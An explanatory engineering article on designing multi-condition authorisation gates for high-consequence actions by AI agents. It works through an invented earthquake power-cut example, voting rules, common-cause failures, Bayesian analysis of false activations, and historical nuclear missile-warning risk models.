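# Fail-safe design of multi-condition authorisation gates for autonomous AI actions

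## What an authorisation gate does and which way it should fail

An authorisation gate blocks an action until stated conditions hold. Engineers use such gates for actions that are hard to reverse, such as firing a weapon, shutting down a chemical plant or signalling a train to proceed. The gate determines whether the machinery is allowed to perform the action, even if it is able to do so at any moment.

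Weapons and industrial safety systems have long used gates of this kind. Developers have recently begun to put them in front of AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software or equipment instead of only producing text. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a paper on high-risk AI actions, examines the conditions under which an action generated by such a system may acquire the authority to affect anything outside it. Many actions don't need strict conditions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) grades actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a wrong one would do, and sends to a human only those that no standing rule already forbids or allows.

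### An example: cutting the power after an earthquake

Suppose an AI agent helps run a regional electricity grid. After a severe earthquake, live cables can ignite gas from broken pipes, so the agent can cut power to the whole region. It may do so only if the grid's operators have switched on an earthquake mode beforehand, ground-motion sensors indicate a severe earthquake, and the control room does not answer when the agent calls.

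The case is invented, but offshore oil platforms do something similar on a smaller scale. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes emergency shutdown systems that stop the main generators once detectors confirm a gas leak or a fire, so that no electrical equipment ignites the gas. In the most severe events, the systems then disconnect the backup supplies too, leaving the platform without power.

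The earthquake gate can go wrong in two ways. False activation means the gate opens although the event it was meant for has not happened. A region then loses power. Lifts stop between floors, water pumps and traffic lights fail, and people on ventilators at home have power only until their batteries run out. Failure to act means the gate stays shut although the event has happened. The power then stays on after an earthquake, and fires start that a cut would have prevented.

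Switching the supply back on does not undo the effects of a false activation. Safety engineers call this error spurious activation and have studied it mostly in the oil and gas industry. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists effects that include lost production, stress on components and new hazards while operators restore the system.

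### Rules for combining conditions

The earthquake gate is a conjunctive, or AND, gate, which opens only if all its conditions hold at once. An OR gate would open if any one of them held. Under k-of-n voting, a gate opens when at least k of n conditions or sensors agree, so AND is the case where k equals n and OR the case where k is one. These rules can be nested, so the sensor condition in the earthquake gate might itself be a two-of-three vote among ground-motion sensors, whose result is then combined by AND with the enabled mode and the unanswered call. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* uses the example of three pressure transmitters voting two-of-three, which still work when one transmitter has failed but not when two have.

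A higher k makes false activation less likely but failure to act more likely. Two shutdown valves in series in a pipeline form a one-of-two vote, because the flow stops if either valve closes. The pair can still stop the flow if one valve sticks open, but it also stops the flow if one closes by mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, conclude more generally that the safer a one-of-n arrangement is, the more prone it is to spurious activation. "Safer" here means more likely to shut the plant down when a shutdown is needed. In a missile launcher, the same arrangement would be less safe, because it would make a mistaken launch more likely.

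In Norway's NSB-94 railway signalling system, as Lundteigen describes it, two safety controllers must both energise their relays before a signal turns green, but either controller alone can remove the green. The system therefore requires agreement to let a train proceed, which could cause a collision, but not to stop one, which at worst causes a delay.

Some designers add conditions up instead. Each warning sign gets a weight, and the system acts as long as the total stays under a threshold. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, objects that a good result on one safety condition can then offset a failure on another. His scheme for AI agents uses an AND rule, under which every mandatory check must return a pass and any fail or unknown blocks the action. He compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. With one set of example weights,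 the scoring rule let through 56 of the 63 cases that called for a block. That number depends heavily on the weights, since the same rule, retuned in hindsight, matched the AND rule on every case. On a further 124 cases, which another vendor's model wrote blind, the AND rule let through 35 of 79 faults because no detector existed for them. All these cases are synthetic and are weak evidence of how often such faults arise in use, but they illustrate that a strict rule protects only against what its conditions cover.

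### Orders, sensors and people

An enabling condition is an order that someone must give in advance, or the gate cannot open. In the example, an operator who hears of a run of small tremors might switch on the earthquake mode for a week. The operator exercises judgement in giving the order, but does so before the situation it covers has arisen.

Sensor confirmation is a condition that holds when instruments report the event, even if the report is false. For example, a lorry hitting the sensor's housing may produce a report of an earthquake when there was none. How much weight a report deserves depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the event actually happens. A gate also needs a coincidence window, the time within which separate signals must overlap to count together, so that a tremor reading on Monday and an unanswered call on Thursday are not combined as evidence of a catastrophe.

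The remaining kind of condition concerns contact with responsible people, and it comes in two opposite forms.

A positive-contact condition holds only when the system reaches a responsible person and that person approves, so silence blocks the action. Approval prompts on AI agents usually have this form. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents, at the middle of three levels of autonomy, must get the user's confirmation before submitting any workflow. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, would require approval before an agent restarts a safety-critical industrial process. If the request times out, the action ends or stays on hold. Zabolotnii makes this a fixed rule, so a required review that misses its deadline leads to a deferral or a stop, never to automatic approval.

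A loss-of-contact condition holds when the system cannot reach the responsible people, so their silence helps to release the action. The earthquake gate has such a condition. An operator who answers the telephone takes back the decision, but an unanswered call brings the gate one step closer to opening.

A gate might reasonably be designed to open when no one responds, because the emergency that calls for action may also leave no one able to approve it. If an earthquake has wrecked the control room, a gate that needs the control room's approval will never open, even if it was built for that emergency. But the agent can't tell whether the silence means a disaster, a severed cable, a crashed exchange or an operator who has stepped into the corridor.

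### Silence that stops and silence that starts

The dead-man's switch on a train is a familiar example of a device that acts when a signal stops. The driver keeps pressure on a handle or pedal, and if the pressure stops, the switch cuts the power and applies the brakes. Interest in the device grew with electric trams and underground trains, whose drivers often worked alone. Steam locomotives also carried a fireman, who could almost always stop the train if the driver collapsed.

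The simple version can fail to stop the train when the driver is incapacitated. In 2003, at Waterfall, south of Sydney, a driver died of a heart attack at the controls and his slumped body kept the pedal down. The switch detected weight on the pedal, and its designers had assumed that weight meant a conscious driver. Modern trains therefore add a vigilance device, which sounds a buzzer every minute or so. The driver must respond, for instance by releasing the pedal and pressing it again. The brakes go on if there is no response, so an unconscious driver's weight on the pedal can no longer keep the train moving.

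A fail-deadly arrangement uses the same logic to opposite effect, so the destructive action goes ahead when control or contact fails. The US Strategic Air Command developed such a switch for its nuclear bombers. Once armed, it would detonate the weapons on board if the aircraft dropped below a set altitude, on the assumption that the enemy had shot it down. In nuclear strategy the purpose is deterrence, because an attacker gains nothing by killing the people who would order retaliation if losing contact with them helps to trigger it. The Soviet Perimeter system is another example. Loss of contact does not have to trigger an automatic response, though. The commanders of Britain's four ballistic-missile submarines hold handwritten letters from the prime minister with orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government, but a person still has to act on them.

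Silence should sometimes start an action instead of stopping one. In 2019 the Garmin G3000, an avionics system for small aircraft, became the first of its class able to fly to the nearest airport and land by itself when the pilot stops responding. Here silence starts a long and complicated action, which most passengers would prefer to no action. Lundteigen gives an industrial case, a Norwegian terminal for captured carbon dioxide that staff run from a control centre about seven kilometres away. In her example design, losing communication with that centre is enough to shut the terminal down, as is a power failure, a confirmed leak or the push of a button. The train, the aircraft, the terminal and the bomber are all designed to act on silence, but the bomber differs from the others in what its action does.

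### Safe for whom, and in which state?

For this reason, the term "fail-safe" has no meaning until someone names the safe state. Lundteigen defines a fail-safe device as one that enters its safe state when certain faults occur, such as a loss of power or of a sensor signal. In her examples, an oil and gas facility should shut down, but some chemical plants must keep running until a reaction is complete, a nuclear power station must keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches an airport.

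A loss of power in a railway signal can be harmless or dangerous, depending on which lamp it affects. Without the green lamp, trains lose permission to proceed, but if the red lamp goes out, a driver may not be warned to stop. A model answer to an NTNU exercise therefore treats the red light as a case for "active" fail-safe design, in which the system moves to a state where all traffic stops and the red lamp stays powered. A shutdown valve can be "passive" and close when it loses power. A fly-by-wire aircraft has to keep operating through the fault, because hardly anyone could fly it without its automatic systems.

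For a destructive action, the safe state is inaction. A gate that controls a weapon should therefore be fail-closed, meaning the action stays blocked when part of the gate breaks or does not respond. For a protective shutdown, inaction may be the danger, so designers commonly let a fault trigger the shutdown. This leads to false activations, and *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* identifies untimely interruption of normal operation as the side effect of such fail-safe design. Protective actions can also cause harm themselves. For example, an airbag that inflates on an open road can make the driver lose control.

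Advice on AI agents sometimes leaves out how to decide which default is safe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that if a user does not reply in time, the agent should ask again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. This is sound but incomplete, because choosing the safe default is the hard part when an agent controls a cooling pump or a power grid.

In the earthquake example, neither state is safe in every situation, because cutting the power protects people from fire but harms those who depend on electricity. Lundteigen would have designers choose the state that is safe in the most critical operating mode. But designers could disagree about whether that mode is the hour after an earthquake or the thousands of ordinary days on which a sensor might break. Leaving the power on is probably the better default, because a failed sensor gives no reason to think an earthquake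 has happened, and crews on the ground can still cut the supply district by district.

### Two principles from computer security

Computer scientists faced the same choice when several people began to share one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information, two of which closely describe an authorisation gate.

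Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a mechanism refuses access unless specified conditions are met. They argue that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in one that lists what to forbid tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, through which outsiders cannot enter and which insiders may use only in an emergency. The door also shows that refusal is not always safe, because a door that failed locked from the inside would trap people in a fire.

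Separation of privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to R. Needham in 1973, calls for a lock that needs two keys instead of one. Different people, organisations or programs can then hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people give the correct command. They extend the principle to any computer system that requires two or more conditions to be met before it permits access.

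Both principles need care when applied to earthquakes rather than files. Saltzer and Schroeder could call a wrongful refusal safe because a user who cannot open a file soon complains. An earthquake gate that has jammed shut may go unnoticed until the earthquake, because nobody tries to open it before then. Engineers therefore test rarely used safety functions at regular intervals.

Separation of privilege works only if the keys are independent of each other. If the ground-motion sensors and the control room's telephone line run through one relay station, a single electrical surge there could cause a false reading and cut off the telephone. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several conditions wrong at the same time.

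The loss-of-contact condition also conflicts with the fail-safe default. A broken telephone line is a fault in the gate, and under a fail-closed design a fault should keep the action blocked, but here it satisfies one of the conditions for release. No gate that counts loss of contact towards release can be fail-closed in all its parts. While the line is down, the earthquake gate depends on the enabling order and the sensors. If the operators have forgotten to switch off the earthquake mode after an exercise, it depends on the sensors alone.

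## How the chances of error combine

A gate that depends on a single sensor opens falsely as often as that sensor errs. Each further condition makes false openings rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the conditions tend to go wrong together.

The chance that two sensors both err equals the chance that one errs multiplied by the chance that the other errs in the same cases. Suppose each of two sensors reports an earthquake falsely 1% of the time. If the second errs half the time that the first does, both err in 0.5% of cases. If an error in the first leaves the second's chance at 1%, both err in only 0.01%. The sensors are then independent, and their chances simply multiply. For a conjunctive gate with n independent conditions, whose chances of a false yes are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

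P(gate opens falsely) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The same product, with the chances of a correct yes in a real emergency, gives the chance that the gate opens when it should.

For k-of-n voting, take n independent sensors with the same chance p of a false report. The chance that one particular set of i sensors errs while the others do not is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such sets, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The gate opens falsely if k or more sensors err, so the formula adds up those cases:

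P(gate opens falsely) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

If three sensors each err independently with probability p, a two-of-three vote is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, because exactly two sensors can err in three ways and all three can err in only one way.

### Three sensors and three voting rules

Suppose the earthquake gate has three ground-motion sensors. When something disturbs them, such as building work or a power surge, each has a 1% chance of falsely reporting an earthquake. Each detects 95% of real earthquakes.

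If all three sensors must agree, the chance of a false activation in any one disturbance is 0.01³, or 0.0001%. The chance of detecting a real earthquake is 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the gate misses one earthquake in seven. Under two-of-three voting, the chance of false activation rises to about 0.03% and the chance of detection to 99.3%. If any one sensor is enough, the chance of false activation is about 3% and the chance of detection about 99.99%.

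Of these rules, only two-of-three both reduces false activations and improves detection compared with a single sensor. It cuts false activations from 1% to 0.03% and raises detection from 95% to 99.3%.

### When one cause fools every sensor

These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent, which is hard to achieve when the sensors are the same make, run the same software and are in the same district. A quarry blast may shake all three, and a software fault may affect them all on the same day.

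Engineers commonly correct for this with the beta-factor model. A fraction β (beta) of each sensor's errors comes from causes that strike every sensor together, and the rest occur independently. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain how this works in the international standard for electronic safety systems. Independent failures bring a group of devices down one at a time, whereas a common cause, in the standard form of the model, brings down all n at once. For a gate that needs all three sensors, the chance of false activation becomes roughly:

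βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If 5% of false reports affect all the sensors together, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. That is 500 times the 0.0001% calculated by assuming independence. A fourth sensor would hardly change the total, because the independent part is already so small, and it would lower detection to 81.5%. For the shared part to be as small as 0.0001%, no more than one false report in 10,000 could have a shared cause.

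| Rule | False activation, independent errors | False activation, 5% of false reports shared | Detection, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-of-three | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 85.7% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.08% | 99.3% |
| One-of-three | 3.0% | 2.9% | 99.99% |

Shared causes of error slightly reduce false activations under the one-of-three rule, because errors that would have caused separate activations now occur together and cause only one. The safety equipment certifier exida describes the same pattern for pairs of devices, where common causes raise the rate of false trips if both devices must agree and lower it if either can cause a trip alone.

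Shared misses, by contrast, make the one-of-three rule miss more earthquakes. It misses about one in 8,000 if the sensors are independent, but about one in 380 if 5% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause. Common causes therefore do the most to increase whichever type of error the designer added the sensors to prevent.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every sensor, whereas a blast might cause false readings in only two of three. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, extends the model with a correction that depends on the voting rule. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) gives formulas with separate common-cause factors for faults that the equipment detects itself, faults that it does not detect, and faults missed by incomplete periodic tests.

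The usual methods also assume identical devices, but an authorisation gate often combines very different ones, such as a sensor and a telephone line. In *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, Nero (2025) proposes a separate beta for each device. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and someone must still supply the betas for the formula.

### How often two false signals overlap

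The calculations so far have counted errors per disturbance. The sensors and the telephone line in the earthquake gate go wrong at different times, and each fault lasts for a while, so the designer needs to know how often two faults overlap.

Suppose false sensor alarms start a times a year and last for a time s, while contact outages start b times a year and last for a time t. An outage overlaps a given alarm if it starts at any point from t before the alarm begins until the alarm ends, which is a span of s + t. On average b(s + t) outages start in that span. With a alarms a year, the number of overlaps a year is about:

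ab(s + t)

The approximation holds when both kinds of fault are rare and brief and neither makes the other more likely.

In the power-cut example, suppose the sensors raise 2 false alarms a year lasting 10 minutes each, and the control room is unreachable 12 times a year for 30 minutes each. Then ab(s + t) is 2 × 12 × (10 + 30) minutes, or 960 minutes. Dividing by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives 0.0018 overlaps a year, or about one every 550 years.

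This figure depends on the length of the coincidence window. If the gate lets a sensor alarm count for an hour after it ends, s becomes 70 minutes and overlaps happen about once every 220 years. A longer window helps the gate catch a real earthquake whose effects arrive one after another, but it also makes unrelated faults more likely to count as coinciding.

Now suppose that 1% of the false sensor alarms share a cause with an outage, such as a surge at the relay station that carries both signals. This adds 2 × 0.01, or 0.02 false coincidences a year, which is one in 50 years. The total is then about one in 46 years, and chance overlaps make up a twelfth of it. Shorter outages or a narrower window would make chance overlaps rarer but would not prevent a surge at the relay station from causing both faults.

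### What share of activations are true

One mistaken power cut in 46 years might sound tolerable. But severe earthquakes are rare too, and anyone deciding whether to trust the gate needs to know how likely it is that an earthquake has happened, given that the gate has opened. Bayes' rule answers this by comparing the rate of true activations with the rate of all activations:

P(event has happened, given that the gate opened) = true activations ÷ (true activations + false activations)

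Suppose that severe earthquakes occur once every 1,000 years on average and that the gate, when enabled, opens in 90% of them. Assume for now that the operators leave the earthquake mode on permanently. True activations then occur at a rate of 0.0009 a year. If the false signals are independent, false activations occur at a rate of 0.0018 a year, and about 33% of activations are true. With the shared cause, the rate of false activations is 0.022 a year, and only about 4% of activations are true.

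For half of all activations to be true, false activations must occur no more than about once every 1,100 years. Designers could not confirm a rate that low by watching the gate for a few decades.

A gate can be worth having even if only a low share of its cuts are correct. At 4%, there are about 24 mistaken cuts for every correct one, so the gate is worth having only if a correct cut prevents more than 24 times the harm that a mistaken one causes. That could be true of a short power cut during a gas leak, but it is much harder to argue for an irreversible action that kills people.

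Weather forecasters work with similar odds. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on how to measure the accuracy of warnings, reports that only one in four US tornado warnings in 2003 was followed by a confirmed tornado. It criticises this measure for giving forecasters no credit for near misses, so some of the "false" warnings were not far wrong. People also only need to take shelter when they receive a tornado warning, which they can do many times with little disruption.

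Bayes' rule also shows how much evidence several sensors provide. An alarm from one of the three ground-motion sensors is 95 times as likely in a real earthquake as in a disturbance (95% divided by 1%), so it multiplies the odds of an earthquake by 95. Three independent alarms multiply the odds by 95³, or about 857,000. If 5% of false reports are shared, the factor for three alarms drops to about 1,700. Two independent sensors would provide stronger evidence than three with this shared flaw, since their alarms would multiply the odds by 95², or about 9,000.

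Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, apply the rule to an intelligence analyst's decision whether to alert a superior, based on signals that may be independent or correlated. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies it to the radars and satellites of the US nuclear command system, and notes that the input probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them.

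### When an enabling order helps

Suppose the operators switch on the earthquake mode for only a tenth of the time, in weeks picked at random. Mistaken power cuts fall from one in 46 years to one in 460, but the gate now responds to only 9% of severe earthquakes instead of 90%. True and false activations both fall tenfold, so the share of activations that are true stays at 4%.

The share improves only if severe earthquakes are more likely in the weeks when the mode is on. If half of all severe earthquakes come in those weeks, which make up a tenth of the time, the share rises to about 17%, or to about 71% without the shared cause. The gate still misses more than half of the earthquakes.

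However, whatever makes the real event more likely may also produce false signals. A run of small tremors that leads an operator to switch on the mode may also jolt sensors and damage telephone lines. If half of the false coincidences also fall in the enabled weeks, the share returns to 4%.

The risk of nuclear war may be spread very unevenly over time. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman judges that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years since 1955. One month is 0.13% of that period, so the risk that month would have been at least 79 times the average. The 10% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Hellman still uses a constant yearly risk for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. An enabling order is useful only to the extent that the person giving it knows when such a month is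 coming.

### The same calculation for missile warning

To detect a missile attack, the United States uses satellites that sense the heat of a launch and radars that track missiles in flight. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) asked how often both would raise a false alarm at once.

Marsh started from six false alarms between 1978 and 1980 and estimated a rate of one a year. If the United States launched on a warning from one kind of sensor, it could launch by mistake after about a year. That was the minimum expected wait, because the president would still have to be convinced. If satellites and radar both had to report an attack, a mistaken launch would require two false alarms to start within 27 minutes of each other, which would leave three minutes to launch before a missile with a half-hour flight arrived.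 Marsh calculated a wait of at least 19,467 years and concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this rule.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the false alarms being independent. If 1% of them appeared on both kinds of sensor, a double alarm would occur once a century. Marsh also reports that in the six cases the sensor site's own displays showed no sign of a launch. The error therefore probably arose beyond the site, in equipment that may serve more than one sensor.

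The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 argument by Carter that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day, but that a failure mode they all share could make the system defeat itself. RAND, a US research institute, likewise describes confirmation by both satellite and radar as a way to screen out alarms that arise on only one kind of sensor.

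### A fault tree for mistaken nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fuller model to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed that the other had attacked. The model covers only false activation. The US military has a measure for the opposite error, failure to launch when validly ordered. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a US Strategic Command instruction that treats the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and carry out every step as testable.

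The model follows the procedure of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs US missile warning. When one sensor system indicates an attack, NORAD calls a missile display conference to examine the report. If a second sensor system supports it, NORAD calls a threat assessment conference. If confidence is high, a missile attack conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedure is similar enough to model with the same steps.

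They draw these steps as a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR gates to trace an accident back to its causes. A mistaken launch in calm times requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat conference AND its promotion to an attack conference AND a decision to launch. Other branches cover crises and nuclear terrorist attacks that look like an attack by the other country, and OR gates join the branches.

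To put numbers on the tree, Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as Poisson processes, meaning that alarms of each type occur at random moments at a constant average rate. An OR gate then adds the rates of its branches, while an AND gate multiplies a rate by the probability of each further condition. If false alarms of type i come xᵢ times a year and lead to a launch only if conditions with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on all hold, the total rate is:

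x = the sum over all types i of xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

If mistaken launches happen at an average rate of x per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e⁻ˣᵗ, which is close to x times t when that product is small.

The alarm rates come from NORAD's record for 1977 to 1983, which Marsh also used. Display conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. There were two threat conferences in each of 1978, 1979 and 1980, and none in the other four years. Marsh attributed the rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling them, so the rise doesn't show that the system was getting worse.

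Many other inputs were uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The mean estimate was a 2% chance of mistaken nuclear war per year, and the median was 0.9%. The 90% range was 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold difference.

### What a crisis changes

In a second version of the model, leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times, so a mistaken launch can happen only in a crisis. The mean estimate falls by about half, to 1%, and the median falls to 0.3%. About half of the risk in the main version therefore comes from crises, even though they are rare in the model. The most likely rate is one crisis in 50 years, the maximum is three, and each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Averaged over these ranges, the two countries spend less than 0.2% of their time in crisis.

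Crises matter so much in the model because they make the gate's conditions easier to meet. Barrett and colleagues quote an account by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence (the general assessment of how likely an attack is), and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence may already point to an attack, so a single false report from either kind of sensor is enough. With the 1% error rate from the earthquake example, the chance of a false result rises from 0.01%, when both sensors must err, to about 2%, when either is enough.

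Blair also wrote that NORAD considered treating an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. This rule applies a loss-of-contact condition to instruments, so an ordinary breakdown would count as evidence of attack. To reflect this, Barrett and colleagues count a display conference that nobody resolves in time as a serious warning during a crisis.

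How often that happens depends on how long leaders have to decide. In the model, the time needed to resolve a false alarm varies randomly around a mean y, and the chance that the alarm is still open after a decision time w is e^(−w/y). For the United States in a crisis, the most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. The most likely value of w is about 20 minutes for a missile launched from Russian territory, which would leave only about 0.3% of false alarms open, and about 3 minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine, which would leave about 40% open. For Russia, the most likely decision time in the submarine case is effectively zero, so almost no false alarms would be resolved in time. At the 1980 rate, there would be about 12 display conferences in a 30-day crisis.

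Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's figures to study only crises. They concluded that, if a country was prepared to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. The 2013 model reused many of their assumptions, including those about decision times, so it is not an independent check on that figure.

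Barrett and colleagues tested two remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both lowered their alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. The lowered alert works like an enabling order given at random times, since it blocks a launch in response to any warning, true or false. To maintain deterrence throughout, the proposal relies on neither country being able to tell when the other is off alert.

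### How much the inputs can bear

The model needs a probability that leaders would launch if they faced an apparently convincing warning. No leader has done so, so there is no rate to measure. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the known cases. After n cases without a launch, this method gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They found one relevant case in calm times, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, so the average is one in three. They found none during crises, so the average there is one in two. Both figures are high, and they come mostly from the starting assumption.

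Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that a threat conference becomes an attack conference from the number of past threat conferences that did not. Assuming fewer false alarms therefore leaves fewer harmless cases to learn from and raises that estimate, which partly cancels the benefit of having fewer alarms.

The threat conferences do not fit the model well. In the model, a threat conference usually means that a second sensor system has supported the first. But according to Marsh, this did not happen in any of the six cases on record, and NORAD had since changed its procedure so that similar errors might not lead to a conference. The number of cases is also slightly uncertain. Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, counted five false alerts within two years, while NORAD's table lists four threat conferences for 1979 and 1980, perhaps because the periods or definitions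 differ.

Barrett and colleagues also used data that were about thirty years old, because NORAD had stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. They warn that some inputs are probably too high, including the chance of a crisis, which reflects Cold War history more than the years since. They also note that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, which would make the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

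Hellman reaches a similar figure, about 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. This agreement adds less support than two independent estimates would, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's earlier work.

The historical record is only a loose check on such estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken nuclear war would count against any model whose best estimate of the risk was above about 8% a year. That record is fully compatible with estimates of both 2% and 0.02% a year.

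## States, timers and defaults in a working gate

The conditions of a gate rarely come true together. An operator may give the enabling order days before any sensor reports shaking, and it takes minutes to establish that nobody is answering a telephone. Some conditions also stop being true before the action takes place. Designers therefore often build a gate as a state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only when listed events occur. The earthquake gate could use these seven:

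| State | What moves the gate on | What a fault or timeout does |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | An operator gives an enabling order with an end date | An unreadable order leaves the gate disabled |
| Enabled | One sensor reports a severe earthquake | A dead sensor adds nothing; when the order runs out, the gate expires |
| Evidence pending | A second sensor agrees within the coincidence window, and the control room does not answer | When the window closes, the gate returns to enabled |
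| Hold | The waiting period ends with every condition still met | A condition that turns false or unknown returns the gate to enabled; a cancellation disables it |
| Permitted | The controller at the circuit breakers repeats the checks and opens them | An unused permit expires after a minute |
| Executed | The cut uses up the enabling order, and the gate expires | If the breakers send no confirmation, the gate records the result as unknown |
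| Expired | An operator gives a new order | The gate stays shut |

Apart from a fault that silences the control room, nearly every fault in the table keeps the power on.

A gate needs a separate rule for lost confirmations, because the action may or may not have happened. It can safely resend a command to open a breaker, since opening it twice has the same effect as opening it once. Resending a bank transfer could move the money twice, so designers of payment systems number each command to let the receiving system ignore a repeat.

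### Missing readings

A sensor can report an earthquake, report no earthquake, or send nothing. Software that allows only true and false has to treat a missing reading as one or the other. If one sensor is dead in the earlier example of a two-of-three vote and counts as a "no", both of the others must report an earthquake, and the chance of detecting a real one falls from 99.3% to about 90%. If the dead sensor counts as a "yes", either of the others is enough, and the chance of a false activation in a disturbance rises from 0.03% to about 2%. Software that keeps the last reading can be worse still, because if a sensor fails during a tremor, the software will go on registering the tremor after it ends.

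A gate can instead keep "unknown" as a third value and carry it through the logic. In a two-out-of-three vote, two sensors reporting an earthquake decide the result whatever the third would have shown. If one sensor reports "yes", one reports "no" and the third reading is missing, the result is "unknown", because the missing reading would have decided it. An AND rule gives "false" if any condition is false, and "unknown" if none is false but at least one is unknown.

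The gate stays shut on both "false" and "unknown", so distinguishing them does not restore the lost detection, but it lets people respond differently. "False" means there is no earthquake, while "unknown" means someone should repair a sensor.

Some software for AI agents makes the same distinction. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), which checks each tool call (an agent's request to run a named function, such as a payment) against written rules before it runs. When a call lacks a required field or contains the wrong type of data, OAP refuses it with a separate reason code. In a public test, 173 of 2,419 refusals, or about 7%, had this code. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* likewise records an action as "Blocked" if a policy forbids it and as "Failed" if a mandatory step, such as a compliance check, could not be completed.

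The loss-of-contact condition needs similar care. The agent gets no answer if the telephone rings in an empty room, if the line is dead, or if its own calling program has crashed. A crashed program should count as unknown, because nobody has tried to reach the control room. A dead line is harder to classify, because either an earthquake or a digger may have cut it. If it counts as silence, accidental damage from a digger helps to open the gate. If it counts as unknown, the gate stays shut even when an earthquake has cut the line.

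### How much silence is worth as evidence

By the time the gate takes silence into account, the sensors have already raised an alarm. Either there has been an earthquake or something has fooled the sensors. The weight of silence is therefore:

P(silence, given the event) ÷ P(silence, given a false sensor alarm)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of an earthquake after the alarm are multiplied by this ratio. The denominator should be the chance of silence when the alarm is false. Telephone records supply the chance of silence on an ordinary day, which is too low because false alarms happen during storms, power surges and building work, which also damage telephone lines.

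Suppose the control room falls silent after 90% of severe earthquakes. The earlier figures were one severe earthquake every 1,000 years and two false alarms a year, so before the agent calls anyone, the odds that an alarm is real are about 1 to 2,000. The table gives the result for different chances that the control room is silent during a false alarm.

| Chance of silence during a false alarm | Weight of silence | Chance that there has been an earthquake |
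|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (outages unrelated to the alarm) | about 1,000 | 33% |
| 1.1% (one alarm in 100 shares a cause with an outage) | 82 | 4% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.05% |

In the last row, silence provides no evidence. A false alarm might cause the silence by keeping the operators too busy to pick up the telephone.

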